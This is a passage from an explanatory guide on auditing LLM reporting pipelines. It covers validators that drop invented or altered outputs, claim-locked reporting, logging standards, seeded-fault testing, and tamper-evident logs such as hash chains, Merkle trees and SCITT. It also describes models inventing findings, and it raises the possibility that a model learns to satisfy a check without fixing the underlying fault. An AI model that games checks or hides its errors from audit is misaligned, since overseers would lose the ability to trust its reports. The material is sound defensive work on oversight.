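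Even separate totals can hide mistakes that cancel out. A faulty log could include F12 twice and leave out F19 and still total 12, so the software should match individual entries as well as totals. A balanced record also doesn't show whether the model chose well, because the 40 findings would still add up if the 30 omitted ones included the most dangerous vulnerability in the network.

### How much the model may decide

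The scanner prompt asks the model for each finding's severity, although the software already has it. If the prompt asked only for identifiers, the fault in F12 couldn't occur and the record wouldn't need before-and-after severities. But the team would no longer see the wrong severity, which is the only hint that the model may have misjudged F12 when it ranked the findings.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) took the idea of giving the model fewer decisions much further in *Provenance Before Prose*. They studied reports based on finished statistical analyses, where the results are fixed before writing starts but the model can still pick different numbers, reverse the direction of an effect or overstate it. They distinguish three levels at which software can control this, and the last column of the table applies that distinction to audit records.

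| Level of control | What the model still decides | What the record needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Text: instructions, output formats, checks afterwards | Claims, numbers, direction, strength and wording | The whole response, with a source for each claim |
| Slot: a template that code fills with the model's choices | Which claims and numbers go into the template | The model's choices and the items it passed over |
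| Claim: a list of claims that code fixes before the model writes | Connecting prose | The list, the rules that produced it and the prose |

The scanner pipeline works mostly at the slot level, since the model chooses the findings and code corrects the details.

Fan and colleagues call their method claim-locked reporting. Code first turns the statistical results into a ledger of claims, creating a claim only if every part of it points to an existing result. A second program checks each claim for known risks without changing it. Based on those checks, a third program can reduce how strongly the report may state a claim, or ban the claim, but it can never increase the allowed strength. Code then prints the numbers and tables from the ledger, and the model writes short passages to connect them.

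One example comes from a brain-imaging study of obesity. The analysis found 10,041 connections between brain regions that differed between obese and normal-weight participants. Only eight remained after the analysis also adjusted for body mass index, the measurement used to define the two groups. A report that gave only the first figure would be numerically correct but badly misleading. The ledger entry therefore records both figures, the 99.9% drop, where in the analysis they came from, a risk label and the permitted strength, "cautious". It also lists phrases the model must not use, such as "independent obesity effect".

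To test the method, Fan and colleagues generated reports repeatedly from the same results and measured how far the numbers in them overlapped. They divided the count of numbers that two reports share by the count of distinct numbers across both. If two reports contain ten numbers each and share eight, the overlap is 8 out of 12, or 67%. For the brain-imaging reports, they ran each combination of two participant groups and two language models five times.

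The five methods that controlled only the text reached between 15% and 32%. A template whose contents the model chose reached 61.1%. The code printed the chosen numbers accurately, but the model chose different ones from run to run. Claim-locked reporting reached 98.5%, a gain of 37.4 points over the template. With only 20 reports per method, the size of the gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 15 to 60 points).

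On summaries of clinical trials, with 800 reports per method, the template reached 79.5% and claim-locked reporting reached 100%. This gain of 20.5 points has a much narrower interval, about 18 to 23. But prescribing an output format alone reached 90%, more than the template did. These summaries are short and contain few numbers, so the model had less room to vary them.

A score near 100% is expected when code prints the numbers, as Fan and colleagues say, and a report can still be wrong because an error in the ledger will appear in every run. They therefore had a reviewer, blinded to the method, compare the direction of the effect in 120 trial summaries per method with the right answer. The template's reports reversed the direction in 17 of the 119 cases with a clear direction. The claim-locked reports never reversed it, although four left it unclear. This is good evidence that the claim-locked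 method preserves a direction somebody has already established, but the comparison didn't test whether the ledger would record the right direction from a raw study.

Claim-locking moves the important decisions from the model to the code, so an auditor would look for the cause of a missing result in the ledger and the rules behind it, not in the model's response. The response still belongs in the record, because the brain-imaging reports averaged 0.75 sentences with strong, unqualified wording, compared with 2.25 for the template.

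The method suits reports where people can decide in advance what to mention. The scanner team uses a model because it has no rule for choosing ten findings out of 40. The team can lock the severities and the names of the affected computers, but it has to record the model's selection.

### What existing formats cover

Ojewale and colleagues propose a ledger for answering a different set of questions. It has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code in the training, deployment and serving software report events as they happen. The store layer adds these events to a log that uses hash chains, explained in a later section, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. In the use layer, auditors verify the log, filter it, compare versions of a system and export the relevant part as evidence.

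Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Each event also has a free-form field for details, two hashes that link it to its neighbours, and an optional signature.

The same log also records people's decisions. An approval might authorise a new model version, a risk waiver might allow a temporary exception to a rule, and an attestation might state that an evaluation is complete. Each entry lists the person responsible, the reasons, the systems it applies to and any conditions. A stricter version of the format could require an approval before every deployment, which would make a missing one easy to spot.

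Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice and then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit their income. The bank could use the ledger to establish which model version and prompt template were running, whether anyone had made an emergency change, and who had approved the launch. It would still have to read the conversation to find out why the advice was bad.

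That conversation might not be in the ledger. For events during everyday use, the format allows hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs elsewhere. The demonstration software stores hashes of each request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. The ledger covers a model's life cycle in much more detail than single outputs. It could show who approved the prompt behind the scanner report, but its core fields wouldn't show that the model invented F47. The team could record F47 in the free-form details, or keep its own records and link them to the ledger through the model and deployment identifiers.

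OpenTelemetry describes individual model calls, so it comes closer to what the scanner team needs. It has fields for the model, settings, errors and token count, but by default it leaves out the instructions, inputs and outputs, which may be sensitive and expensive to store. An operator can choose to record them in the log, or store them separately and log a reference. The documentation still lists a common way to write those references as a to-do item.

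Standard fields cover little of what happens after the response arrives. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an evaluation event with a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail" and an explanation. The event applies to the response as a whole, so the scanner team could mark its response as a fail but would have no standard field for recording two dropped entries and one modified entry.

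A score for the whole response can also miss errors that are visible only in the details. In one of Fan and colleagues' trials, a model wrote that the measured value had increased when it had decreased. The report still received a perfect automatic factuality score of 1.00 because its numbers appeared in the source.

The conventions aren't finished either. OpenTelemetry moved them into their own repository in 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had no official release on 21 August. Field names may change, so a team using the conventions should note which version it followed.

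Birkholz and colleagues' draft is also work in progress, with a revised version dated 31 August 2026. It compares eleven laws and standards and identifies eleven requirements that most of them share, including automatic logging, timestamps, the identity of whoever acted, and inputs and outputs. None of the eleven specifically covers what happens to an output between the model and the reader, so a pipeline could meet them all and still leave no record that a validator had removed F47.

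The closest match for that step is Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails*, part of a software library for security checks. It has fields for the decision, a machine-readable code, a readable reason, whether the check modified the content, and the versions of the check and the policy behind it. Only the decision and the type of content are required. In the Python version, operators can also record the content before and after the check, but again they have to switch this on.

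The library also has an optional field that identifies what the check examined. The scanner team could probably give each of the 12 entries its own identifier and log 12 decisions. The library can also log checks on the model's input, but none of these fields shows which of the items given to the model it left out. The team would still have to keep the list of 40 and work out the omissions itself.

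## What do dropped and modified outputs show about the controls?

The log line for F47 shows that the validator removed an entry the model had invented, but not whether the team can rely on the validator for its next hundred reports. Financial auditors have the same problem when a company shows them a control that worked once, so they test two things separately.

### Design and operation

A control is any step meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a second signature on large payments. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the US body that oversees company auditors (the PCAOB), the auditor tests a control's design by assessing whether it would prevent or catch serious errors if staff carried it out as prescribed. The auditor tests its operation by checking that staff do carry it out that way and have the authority and skill to do so.

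A control can be deficient in design or in operation without being deficient in both. The scanner team's validator corrected F12's severity as its rule required but did not change the ranking. If the team also wanted it to protect the ranking, the validator has a deficiency in design, which running it more reliably won't fix. It would have had a deficiency in operation if, for example, a software update had switched it off for a week.

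*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model answers questions about 532 infants by writing database queries. Ordinary code and a second model then check each answer. If an answer fails, the first model gets one chance to repair it, after which the system declines to answer and returns codes for the failed checks. Dehkalani and colleagues prove that, if the database and the checks work correctly, the system cannot release an answer that violates a property the checks cover. But their experiments tested only the first model, which was right in 83 of 125 responses. Nobody has yet measured how many of the 42 wrong responses the checks would have stopped.

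A dropped output is evidence about a control's operation, and the audit record can strengthen that evidence. PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. An auditor with the scanner team's record can use the strongest test. The auditor confirms that F47 is not among the 40 provided items, then runs the same version of the validator on the stored response to check whether all 12 outcomes match the log. If they do, there is little doubt that the control ran on this call and acted on a real fault.

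This evidence still covers only one call and one kind of fault. PCAOB gives more weight to tests that cover a longer period, and notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. An invented finding in an issued report would be enough to show that the validator had failed, although PCAOB doesn't require a control to work every time to count as effective.

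### Silent drops

Some validators keep no record of what they drop. netrecon's *Writing a diagnostic LLM that doesn’t lie* describes a tool that compares two snapshots of a website's settings and has a model explain what changed. The model must cite an entry in the list of changes for every claim, and code then discards any citation that doesn't match the list. The line that discards them is commented "silent drop", and the published code neither raises an error nor logs what it discarded.

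Dropping citations outside the list protects readers from false citations, but the claim can stay in the text without one. netrecon argues that a human reviewer will notice an explanation with few citations. That seems a weak signal even for a methodical reviewer, since an explanation with one citation looks the same whether the model wrote one or wrote four and three were dropped. netrecon also says that the model quickly learns that citations outside the list don't help it. The published code doesn't report dropped citations to the model, so it is hard to see how the model would learn this, and netrecon would need a log of the drops to find out whether it does.

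Recording what a control drops or changes takes a few more lines of code. In *Evidence-Bounded Mental Health Reasoning from Heterogeneous Speech Protocols*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a validator for reports that screen people for depression and similar conditions from their speech. It removes or rewrites claims that the evidence can't support, such as a remark on how someone sounded when the system had only a transcript. It also records the reason for each block, and the report has a field for blocked claims. On new cases, the finished reports broke none of the rules, which is unsurprising because the validator and the score use the same ones. The blocked claims would reveal more about the model, since they show how often it made unsupported claims.

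### When a check removes correct answers

A reason code identifies the rule an entry broke, but an entry can break a rule and still be right. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happened in a system that compares medical bills with the doctor's notes.

The system has two layers. In the first, ordinary software finds the fee catalogue in force on the treatment date. It then checks that each billed code exists, that the quantity is within the maximum and that no two codes exclude each other. In the second layer, a model reads the notes and gives each item one of three verdicts: the notes support it, they contradict it, or they lack a required detail.

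A verdict of "support" or "contradiction" needs a word-for-word quotation from the notes. If the model doesn't supply a quotation that appears in the notes, code replaces the verdict with "decision basis incomplete" and logs the missing evidence as the cause. The system then can't approve the bill. It rejects the bill if something else on it already requires rejection, and otherwise makes no decision. The record keeps both the model's raw verdict and the final one.

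Hölter and colleagues tested this on 36 invented cases, which Claude Fable 5 drafted and two of the researchers edited. Four models, run on local computers, each judged 79 billed items twice, once with the catalogue's list of required details and once without it, producing about 630 verdicts. The quotation check changed 21 of them, 19 of which had been correct.

In one such case, the notes recorded an injection and expressly stated that the doctor had not carried out an examination, but the bill included the examination. Google's Gemma 4 correctly returned "contradiction" but quoted nothing, so the check replaced its verdict and the case ended as "not evaluable" instead of rejected. In the run without the list of required details, the same model gave the same verdict and quoted the sentence, and the case was correctly rejected.

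The check worked as designed all 21 times, because none of those verdicts came with a valid quotation. But it stopped two wrong verdicts and lost 19 right ones. A record with only the final verdicts would have shown 21 interventions, which a reader could easily have mistaken for 21 errors caught.

Whether the system declines to decide too often depends on how serious a mistake would be. When it declines, someone has to look at the bill, but a wrong approval could lead to payment for treatment that never took place. Hölter and colleagues also gave each model the notes, the bill and the whole catalogue in a single prompt and let it decide everything itself, with no quotation check.

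| Model | Correct outcomes out of 36: two layers | Correct outcomes out of 36: single prompt | Wrong approvals: two layers | Wrong approvals: single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma (27B) | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Across the four models, the two-layer system got fewer outcomes right than the single prompt (111 of 144, compared with 118), but it also wrongly approved fewer bills (six, compared with 16). Nearly all of the reduction in wrong approvals comes from MedGemma. Each model ran only once, and the two set-ups differ in more than the quotation check, so these totals don't isolate the check's effect.

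Hölter and colleagues could tell that 19 of the verdicts were correct because they had written down the right answers beforehand. In everyday use nobody has done this, so someone would have to review a sample of the dropped outputs by hand, which is possible only if the record keeps them in full.

The "must quote the notes" check is also weaker than it sounds, because it tests only whether the quoted characters occur in the notes and include at least one letter or digit. A single letter can pass. So can an irrelevant sentence: in the case above, a model could have approved the examination and quoted the sentence about the injection. Requiring a minimum length would fix only the first problem.

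This limit exists because code can establish with certainty whether a string occurs in a text, but judging whether a sentence supports a verdict requires understanding it, which is the task the system gives to the model. A second model could judge relevance, but its judgement would also need checking. A verdict that a detail is missing needs no quotation, so the check cannot catch wrong verdicts of that kind.

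### Tracing a withheld claim to the check it failed

A pipeline with several checks needs to record the result of each one. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, describe a system that decides whether an AI agent may report a finding from brain scans. A model writes a plan for the analysis, and the system locks the plan before anyone sees results. Code then runs the analysis and applies five checks:

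- whether the result survives a correction for every test the agent tried
- whether a difference between scanners, sites or software could explain it
- whether the sample was large enough
- whether at least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree
- whether the effect appears again in separate data

Under the strictest of its three standards, CONFIRM withholds a claim that fails any of these.

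One withheld claim was that, among people with normal cognition, older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The scans had been processed with four versions of a program, and the version used was associated with the participant's age. The plan didn't adjust for the version, so the software might have produced part of the apparent effect of age. Because the record showed which check had failed, the model could add the program version to the plan. The revised claim passed all five checks and held up on data the system had set aside. The original claim had not held up on that data.

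Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 215 withheld claims to measure how much it helps to know which check a claim failed. When the model was told which check had failed, 70 of its revisions passed, compared with 49 when it was told only that the claim had failed. On the data kept aside, 17% of the tested revisions held up when the model knew the failed check and 7% when it did not. Telling a model which check its claim failed could also teach it to satisfy the check without fixing the problem. CONFIRM limits this by forbidding changes to the question or the thresholds and by making the statistical test stricter with every attempt.

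A claim can fail several checks, but CONFIRM displays only one label, chosen by a fixed order of priority. A claim with both a scanner problem and a failed replication appears as "fragile", not as "non-replicated", so counting the labels would underestimate how often replication failed. CONFIRM avoids this by also storing the result of every check. The scanner team has a smaller version of the same problem if the model returns F47 twice and the validator stops at the first reason it finds.

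The stored results also help to judge how serious it is when a control withholds supported claims. The strictest standard withheld 59% of the 51 claims that published research supports, but 87% of those withheld claims had failed to replicate in the separate data. Some of them may be false despite the literature, and others may be real effects that didn't show up in these datasets. Although the loss looks much worse than the one in the billing study, a failed replication is in either case a better reason to withhold a claim than a missing quotation.

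### What a month without drops can mean

If the scanner team's validator drops nothing for a month, the model may have made no mistakes, but the validator may also have stopped running, or run every day and failed to detect the model's mistakes. Under a PCAOB rule for the equivalent situation in accounting, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts can't infer that the controls work and has to test them directly.

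The team can tell whether the validator ran if it logs accepted entries as well as dropped ones. For the original scanner call, the nine "unchanged" lines, each with the validator's version number, are evidence that it checked those entries. If the log contains only interventions, a month in which nothing needed correcting looks the same as a month with the validator switched off. The software must also not write "unchanged" by default when the validator crashes. Dehkalani and colleagues' design avoids this because it gives no answer when the validating model is unavailable or returns a malformed response.

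Logging accepted entries still doesn't show whether the validator can detect a fault. Reworded labels made Lu and colleagues' exact-match code miss about half the planted errors. The code still ran normally, and its findings would have looked like those for a table with half as many errors.

A fall in the number of drops is just as ambiguous. If the scanner team's drops go from 20 a month to five, the model may have improved, or its mistakes may have changed into a form that the rules don't cover. For example, it may have stopped inventing findings but started choosing real ones that don't matter. Someone may also have relaxed a rule, which should show up as a change in the validator's version number.

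### Seeded faults and what they can prove

The team can test whether the validator catches faults by seeding some deliberately. A validator that misses some faults could still catch every seeded one by chance, but this becomes less likely as the team seeds more faults.

Suppose the validator catches a proportion *p* of all faults of some kind, and the team seeds *k* of them, chosen independently. The chance that it catches all of them is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *p*ᵏ. If it does catch them all, the team can reject any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The lowest value left is the one for which *p*ᵏ = 0.05, which gives

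95% lower bound on the catch rate = 0.05^(1/k)

Ten catches out of ten therefore support a catch rate of only about 74%. Supporting a rate of about 95% takes 59 catches out of 59, and supporting 99% takes 299 out of 299. If the validator misses one of the 59, the supported rate falls to about 92%, using a longer version of the formula. The miss is probably more useful to the team than the percentage, because it identifies a fault that the validator will let through every time.

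The faults have to differ from one another. A validator returns the same result for the same input, so testing it with F99 59 times amounts to one test. The team could use an identifier from last month's scan, an identifier with a digit missing, a severity level that the scanner doesn't have, and a duplicate nine lines after the original.

The bound also holds only for faults like the ones seeded. Wei and colleagues built 150 claims with deliberate flaws, and CONFIRM's strictest standard rejected them all, so the formula gives a lower bound of about 98% on the catch rate. That figure applies to their mix of flaws, which included 42 claims that compared groups scanned mostly at different sites but only three that failed to replicate. With only three claims of that last type, the lower bound for catching them is just 37%.

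None of the 150 flawed claims was designed specifically to test the check on alternative analyses. CONFIRM still rejected all of them when Wei and colleagues switched that check off, so its perfect score is little evidence that the check works. Switching off the check for scanner and site differences let through 24% of the flawed claims.

On the same set of faults, four other methods of deciding what to report accepted between 23% and 38% of the flawed claims. Two of these methods used language models as judges. Most of the four methods' mistakes involved the site differences, and the language models made these mistakes even though their prompts contained the evidence of the problem.

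A bound can also stop applying when the inputs change. Lu and colleagues' code caught every one of up to 150 planted errors when the labels had the expected wording, which again supports a catch rate of at least about 98%, but that figure didn't hold for reworded labels. They also planted only types of error that the code had rules for, so the test couldn't reveal a type nobody had thought of.

Seeding works best in the pipeline that produces the real reports. A test on a separate copy shows that the copy works, but not that the live software calls the validator. The team should insert the faults after the model responds and mark them in the record so that nobody counts them as the model's mistakes. Before the report is issued, the software should remove any faults the validator missed. PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. Similarly,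 if the scanner team always uses the same faults, programmers may write rules that catch only those. The team also needs to test each new version of the validator.

### Edits by people

The analyst is also a control, so the analyst's edits are the same kind of evidence as the validator's changes. If the analyst deletes an entry that the validator accepted, the record of that deletion shows that the human review operated. It may also reveal a fault that the validator has no rule for.

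An unedited draft is much harder to interpret. The analyst may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have signed without reading, and the signature doesn't show which. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the PCAOB, which regulates auditors, warned that confirming a manager's sign-off on a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective.

An experiment with doctors suggests that people often miss errors in AI drafts. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*,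 an outline of the same study, reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft.

These figures also show that editing a draft doesn't prove that someone read it carefully. If at most nine doctors sent a given draft unedited and at least 13 missed its error, at least four edited the draft and left the error in. Specialists with time to check can also do badly. Lu and colleagues gave each of seven biostatisticians one set of tables and between 15 minutes and about an hour to check it. On average, they found 47% of the planted errors, and roughly half of the problems they reported weren't planted errors.

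Axon has built two optional controls of this kind into Draft One. The first requires the officer to change a minimum share of the draft's words, between 10% and 40%. According to Axon's user guide, moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement without checking any facts. An officer with an accurate draft would also have to change it needlessly. Departments can make the threshold a recommendation instead.

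The second control is an absurd sentence planted in the draft to test whether the officer reads it. Few departments seem to have wanted this control at first. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies told the company they wouldn't use it. The software rejects any report that still contains a planted sentence, so every submitted report has passed the test, whether the officer noticed the sentence on a first reading or searched for it after a rejection.

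To measure officers' attention, a department could log which planted sentences remained when an officer first tried to submit the report. It would also need to plant more plausible errors, such as a wrong street or a threat that nobody made. These are too dangerous to put in a live police report because an error the officer missed could end up in court. The department would have to use old cases instead, as the Australian test of Draft One did.

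## How can an auditor tell that the record is complete and unaltered?

Rerunning the validator on the scanner team's stored response is a strong test only if that response is the one the model returned. The team keeps its own records and may have reasons to alter them. Someone could delete the line about F47, so that the model appears to have invented nothing, or remove the whole call. An auditor therefore has to check whether any records have been changed or are missing. Good methods for detecting changes have existed since the early 1990s. Missing records are harder to detect, because a call that nobody logged leaves nothing to inspect.

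### A chain of three records

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the example of a laboratory notebook. Scientists write dated entries on sewn, numbered pages and leave none blank, so anyone who later inserts or removes a page leaves traces. Digital files have no such binding, so Haber and Stornetta used cryptographic hash functions instead.

The content hashes in the audit record come from a cryptographic hash function. Its output always has the same length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256), and finding two different texts with the same hash is infeasible. But a hash stored next to each record gives little protection, because anyone who can change the record can also replace its hash.

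A hash chain makes changes harder to hide by feeding each record's hash into the calculation of the next one. Ojewale and colleagues use this method in their demonstration software. The first record has no predecessor, so the software combines it with the fixed word "GENESIS". For three scanner calls, with H as the hash function, the calculation is:

hash 1 = H("GENESIS" + record 1)

hash 2 = H(hash 1 + record 2)

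hash 3 = H(hash 2 + record 3)

With invented hashes of four characters, the log could look like this:

| Record | Contents, shortened | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scan-0216: 10 returned, 0 dropped | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | scan-0217: 12 returned, 2 dropped | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | scan-0218: 11 returned, 1 dropped | b904 | 2fa8 |

To check the log, the auditor repeats the calculation from the first record and looks for the first hash that doesn't match. Suppose someone has removed F47 from record 2, which now shows 11 returned entries and one dropped. The auditor's calculation for that record gives 51d3, but the log contains b904. If that person also replaced b904 with 51d3, record 2 passes the check but record 3 fails, because it still contains b904 as the previous hash. Deleting record 2 or swapping the order of the records also causes a mismatch at record 3.

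### What the keeper of the chain can still do

Computing the hashes requires no secret, so anyone who can edit the whole log can hide a change. After changing record 2, they put its new hash, 51d3, into record 3 and compute a new hash for record 3, say e660. Every link now matches. A longer chain means more hashes to recompute, but hashing is fast.

Cutting off the end is even easier, because if someone deletes record 3, the first two records still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but that claim is too strong if the auditor has only the log. Digital signatures don't solve the problem either if the team holds the signing key, because the team can sign the rewritten records.

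The team can make both frauds detectable by giving a recent hash to someone it doesn't control. If an outside auditor received 2fa8 on the day of the third call, the auditor can detect both frauds, because the rewritten chain ends in e660 and the shortened one in b904. That one hash is enough to check all three records, and would be enough for a million. The auditor can hold it without seeing the records, and learns almost nothing about them from it unless they are short enough to guess.

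A lodged hash doesn't protect records made after it. A team that lodges a hash every midnight can rewrite the day's records until then. The method also can't detect changes made before the software computed the hash. Haber and Stornetta warned that a time-stamp shows when somebody stamped a document, and that the document itself may be older. The pipeline should therefore hash and lodge each record as soon as it is written, to leave little time for anyone to alter it.

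A hash can be stored in several places. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, a time-stamping service chains together the requests of all its clients, so each client's certificate contains information from the one before. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client to produce theirs, then the client after that. The only remaining way to cheat is to fake a chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would follow. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested printing a daily hash in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. They also described a company that chains its own accounting records and sends the final hash for each period to a shared service. The scanner team could do the same with its audit trail.

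How much protection the team needs depends on whom the auditor suspects. Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for an untrusted machine. An attacker who captures the machine can't secretly change entries made before the capture. That suits a company worried about intruders, but an outside auditor also has to consider that the company itself may have been dishonest from the start.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) makes this second assumption and treats the log's keeper as completely untrusted. Such a keeper could maintain two versions, each internally valid, and show one to the regulator and the other to a court. Auditors can catch this only if they compare the hashes they have received or if the keeper has to publish each hash where everyone sees the same one. Somebody also has to examine the records, because even with sound cryptography, a keeper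 who knows that nobody will ever check a record can change it without risk of being caught.

### One record among a million

To check an old record against a lodged hash, the auditor has to work through every record in between. This is slow and may expose material unrelated to the case. For example, a defence lawyer verifying the record behind one police report should not see the records behind several thousand others.

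Bayer and colleagues avoided this with a hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used earlier for another purpose. Suppose the log has eight records. The software hashes each one, combines the eight hashes in pairs to get four, combines those to get two, and combines the last two into a single hash, the root. The team lodges only the root.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the team hands over the record and three hashes: one for record 4, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 8 together. The lawyer hashes record 3 and then calculates:

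hash of 3–4 = H(hash of 3 + hash of 4)

hash of 1–4 = H(hash of 1–2 + hash of 3–4)

root = H(hash of 1–4 + hash of 5–8)

If the result equals the lodged root, record 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the team lodged the root. The lawyer can confirm this without seeing any of the other seven records.

Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. A proof of 20 hashes is therefore enough for 2²⁰ records, or just over a million, and takes up 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach's tree needed three kilobytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events, while they estimated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

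A proof for one record doesn't show that the rest of the log is intact. Crosby and Wallach added a proof that a later version of the log contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the log had three records on Monday and seven on Tuesday, and the auditor holds both roots. The team supplies five hashes, covering records 1 and 2 together, record 3, record 4, records 5 and 6 together, and record 7. The auditor rebuilds Monday's root from the first two hashes and Tuesday's from all five. If both match the roots the auditor holds, Tuesday's log begins with Monday's three records, unchanged and in the same order.

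Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second, including signatures, on a single processor core. That is far more than a reporting pipeline would produce.

### Receipts and the SCITT architecture

Organisations that want to lodge hashes with an outsider need a common way of doing it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. The standard is usually known as SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. It deals mainly with software products, and its examples of what to register include the results of vulnerability scans, but it allows other uses.

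An issuer, here the scanner team, signs a statement with a secret key so that others can check who made it. A transparency service run by someone else checks that the statement meets its registration policy and adds it to an append-only log. The service then returns a receipt, which is a proof, signed by the service, that the statement is in the log. The statement may be encrypted, so the service doesn't need to be able to read it.

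A year later, an auditor can check the team's record against the receipt without contacting the service. An auditor with access to the service can also list everything the team has registered. If the list includes a statement for scan-0217 and the team can't produce the record, the auditor knows that a record is missing and roughly when it was made.

The service could also cheat by showing different logs to different people. To guard against this, an issuer can register the same statement with several services, which would all have to cooperate in the fraud. Certificate Transparency already does this kind of logging for the certificates that identify websites, and SCITT generalises it. But according to the standard, transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", so a team can register a false statement and get a valid receipt for it.

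### One request, one outcome

The methods described so far protect records that the software has already written. To find missing records, an auditor needs a rule about which records should exist. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes such a rule for AI systems that refuse some requests, and cites the Grok affair as the reason for it. The version of 24 October 2026 is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit. The IETF has not endorsed it, though it has endorsed the SCITT standard on which the draft builds.

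Under the draft, the software logs an attempt as soon as a request arrives, before any safety check begins. It later logs one outcome, which is a denial, a generation or an error, and which carries the identifier of the attempt. This gives the completeness invariant:

attempts = denials + generations + errors

The software logs each request before the safety filter judges it, so a request whose outcome the operator would like to hide is already in the log. If the software logged requests only after the filter had judged them, the operator could leave out the awkward ones and the remaining entries would still match up.

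Suppose an image generator's log for one minute contains five attempts:

| Attempt | Logged outcome |
|---|---|
| A1 | generation |
| A2 | denial |
| A3 | generation |
| A4 | none |
| A5 | error |

There are five attempts but only four outcomes (one denial, two generations and one error). The auditor can now ask the operator why A4 has no outcome. The system may have crashed, a human reviewer may still be considering the request, or someone may have deleted the record of an image that the system should have refused to make. Kamimura recommends that operators document how long outcomes normally take. If the operator has promised an outcome within ten minutes and A4 is a day old, a request still in progress no longer explains the missing outcome.

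As with the entries in a single call, the auditor must match identifiers as well as totals, because a second outcome for A2 would hide the gap at A4 in the totals. The draft treats a second outcome as a data integrity failure, and an outcome without an attempt as either a fabrication or a logging fault. The transparency service doesn't check any of this, so the invariant has no effect until an auditor checks it.

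The rule also applies to the scanner team. Its software would log scan-0217 before sending the prompt, then log a response, a refusal or an error. The rule accounts for whole calls, while the team's other equations account for the items and entries within each call.

### What the balance misses

An operator who deletes A4 together with its outcome is left with four attempts and four outcomes, so the counts still match. Kamimura acknowledges this and points to the same remedy as for a hash chain, an outside commitment to the full set of registered events. How much an operator can hide then depends on how soon events are registered. The draft suggests registering them daily for voluntary transparency, within minutes where regulators require records, and within seconds for the highest assurance. With daily registration, an operator has up to a day to delete an attempt and its outcome.

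This method can't detect a request that the software never logged. The draft mentions hardware that can prove which program a machine is running, but adds that this proof alone doesn't show that the program logged every request. The operator and the transparency service could also collude. Or the software could log a denial for A4 and deliver the image anyway, and the log would still balance even though that entry was false.

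The previous version of the draft stated that logging the attempt first "prevents" selective logging, but the October version claims only to make some of it detectable. The invariant's arithmetic is sound, but its value in a real dispute is untested. Kamimura reports that no outside organisation is known to have implemented the format and that no regulator, court or auditor has accepted evidence in it.

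### Counts that the operator doesn't keep

An auditor can look for unlogged calls by comparing the record with a count kept by someone else. If the scanner team rents its model, the provider counts the team's calls to bill for them. Suppose the team's record for March contains 412 calls and the provider's statement shows 430. The 18 extra calls may be retries that the software failed to log, a programmer's experiments on the same account, or calls that someone deleted from the record. The team can rule out the experiments by giving the reporting pipeline its own account.

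If the provider assigns an identifier to each request, the team's software can store it in the record. An auditor can then compare the team's records with the provider's list request by request, instead of comparing only the totals. The auditor should get the list directly from the provider, because a copy that passes through the team is much weaker evidence.

A bill based on the amount of text can expose a subtler omission. If a team generated ten responses and recorded only the one it liked, the bill would still cover all ten. Axon's internal tracking of Draft One reports, which helped the Colorado department, similarly provided a second count.

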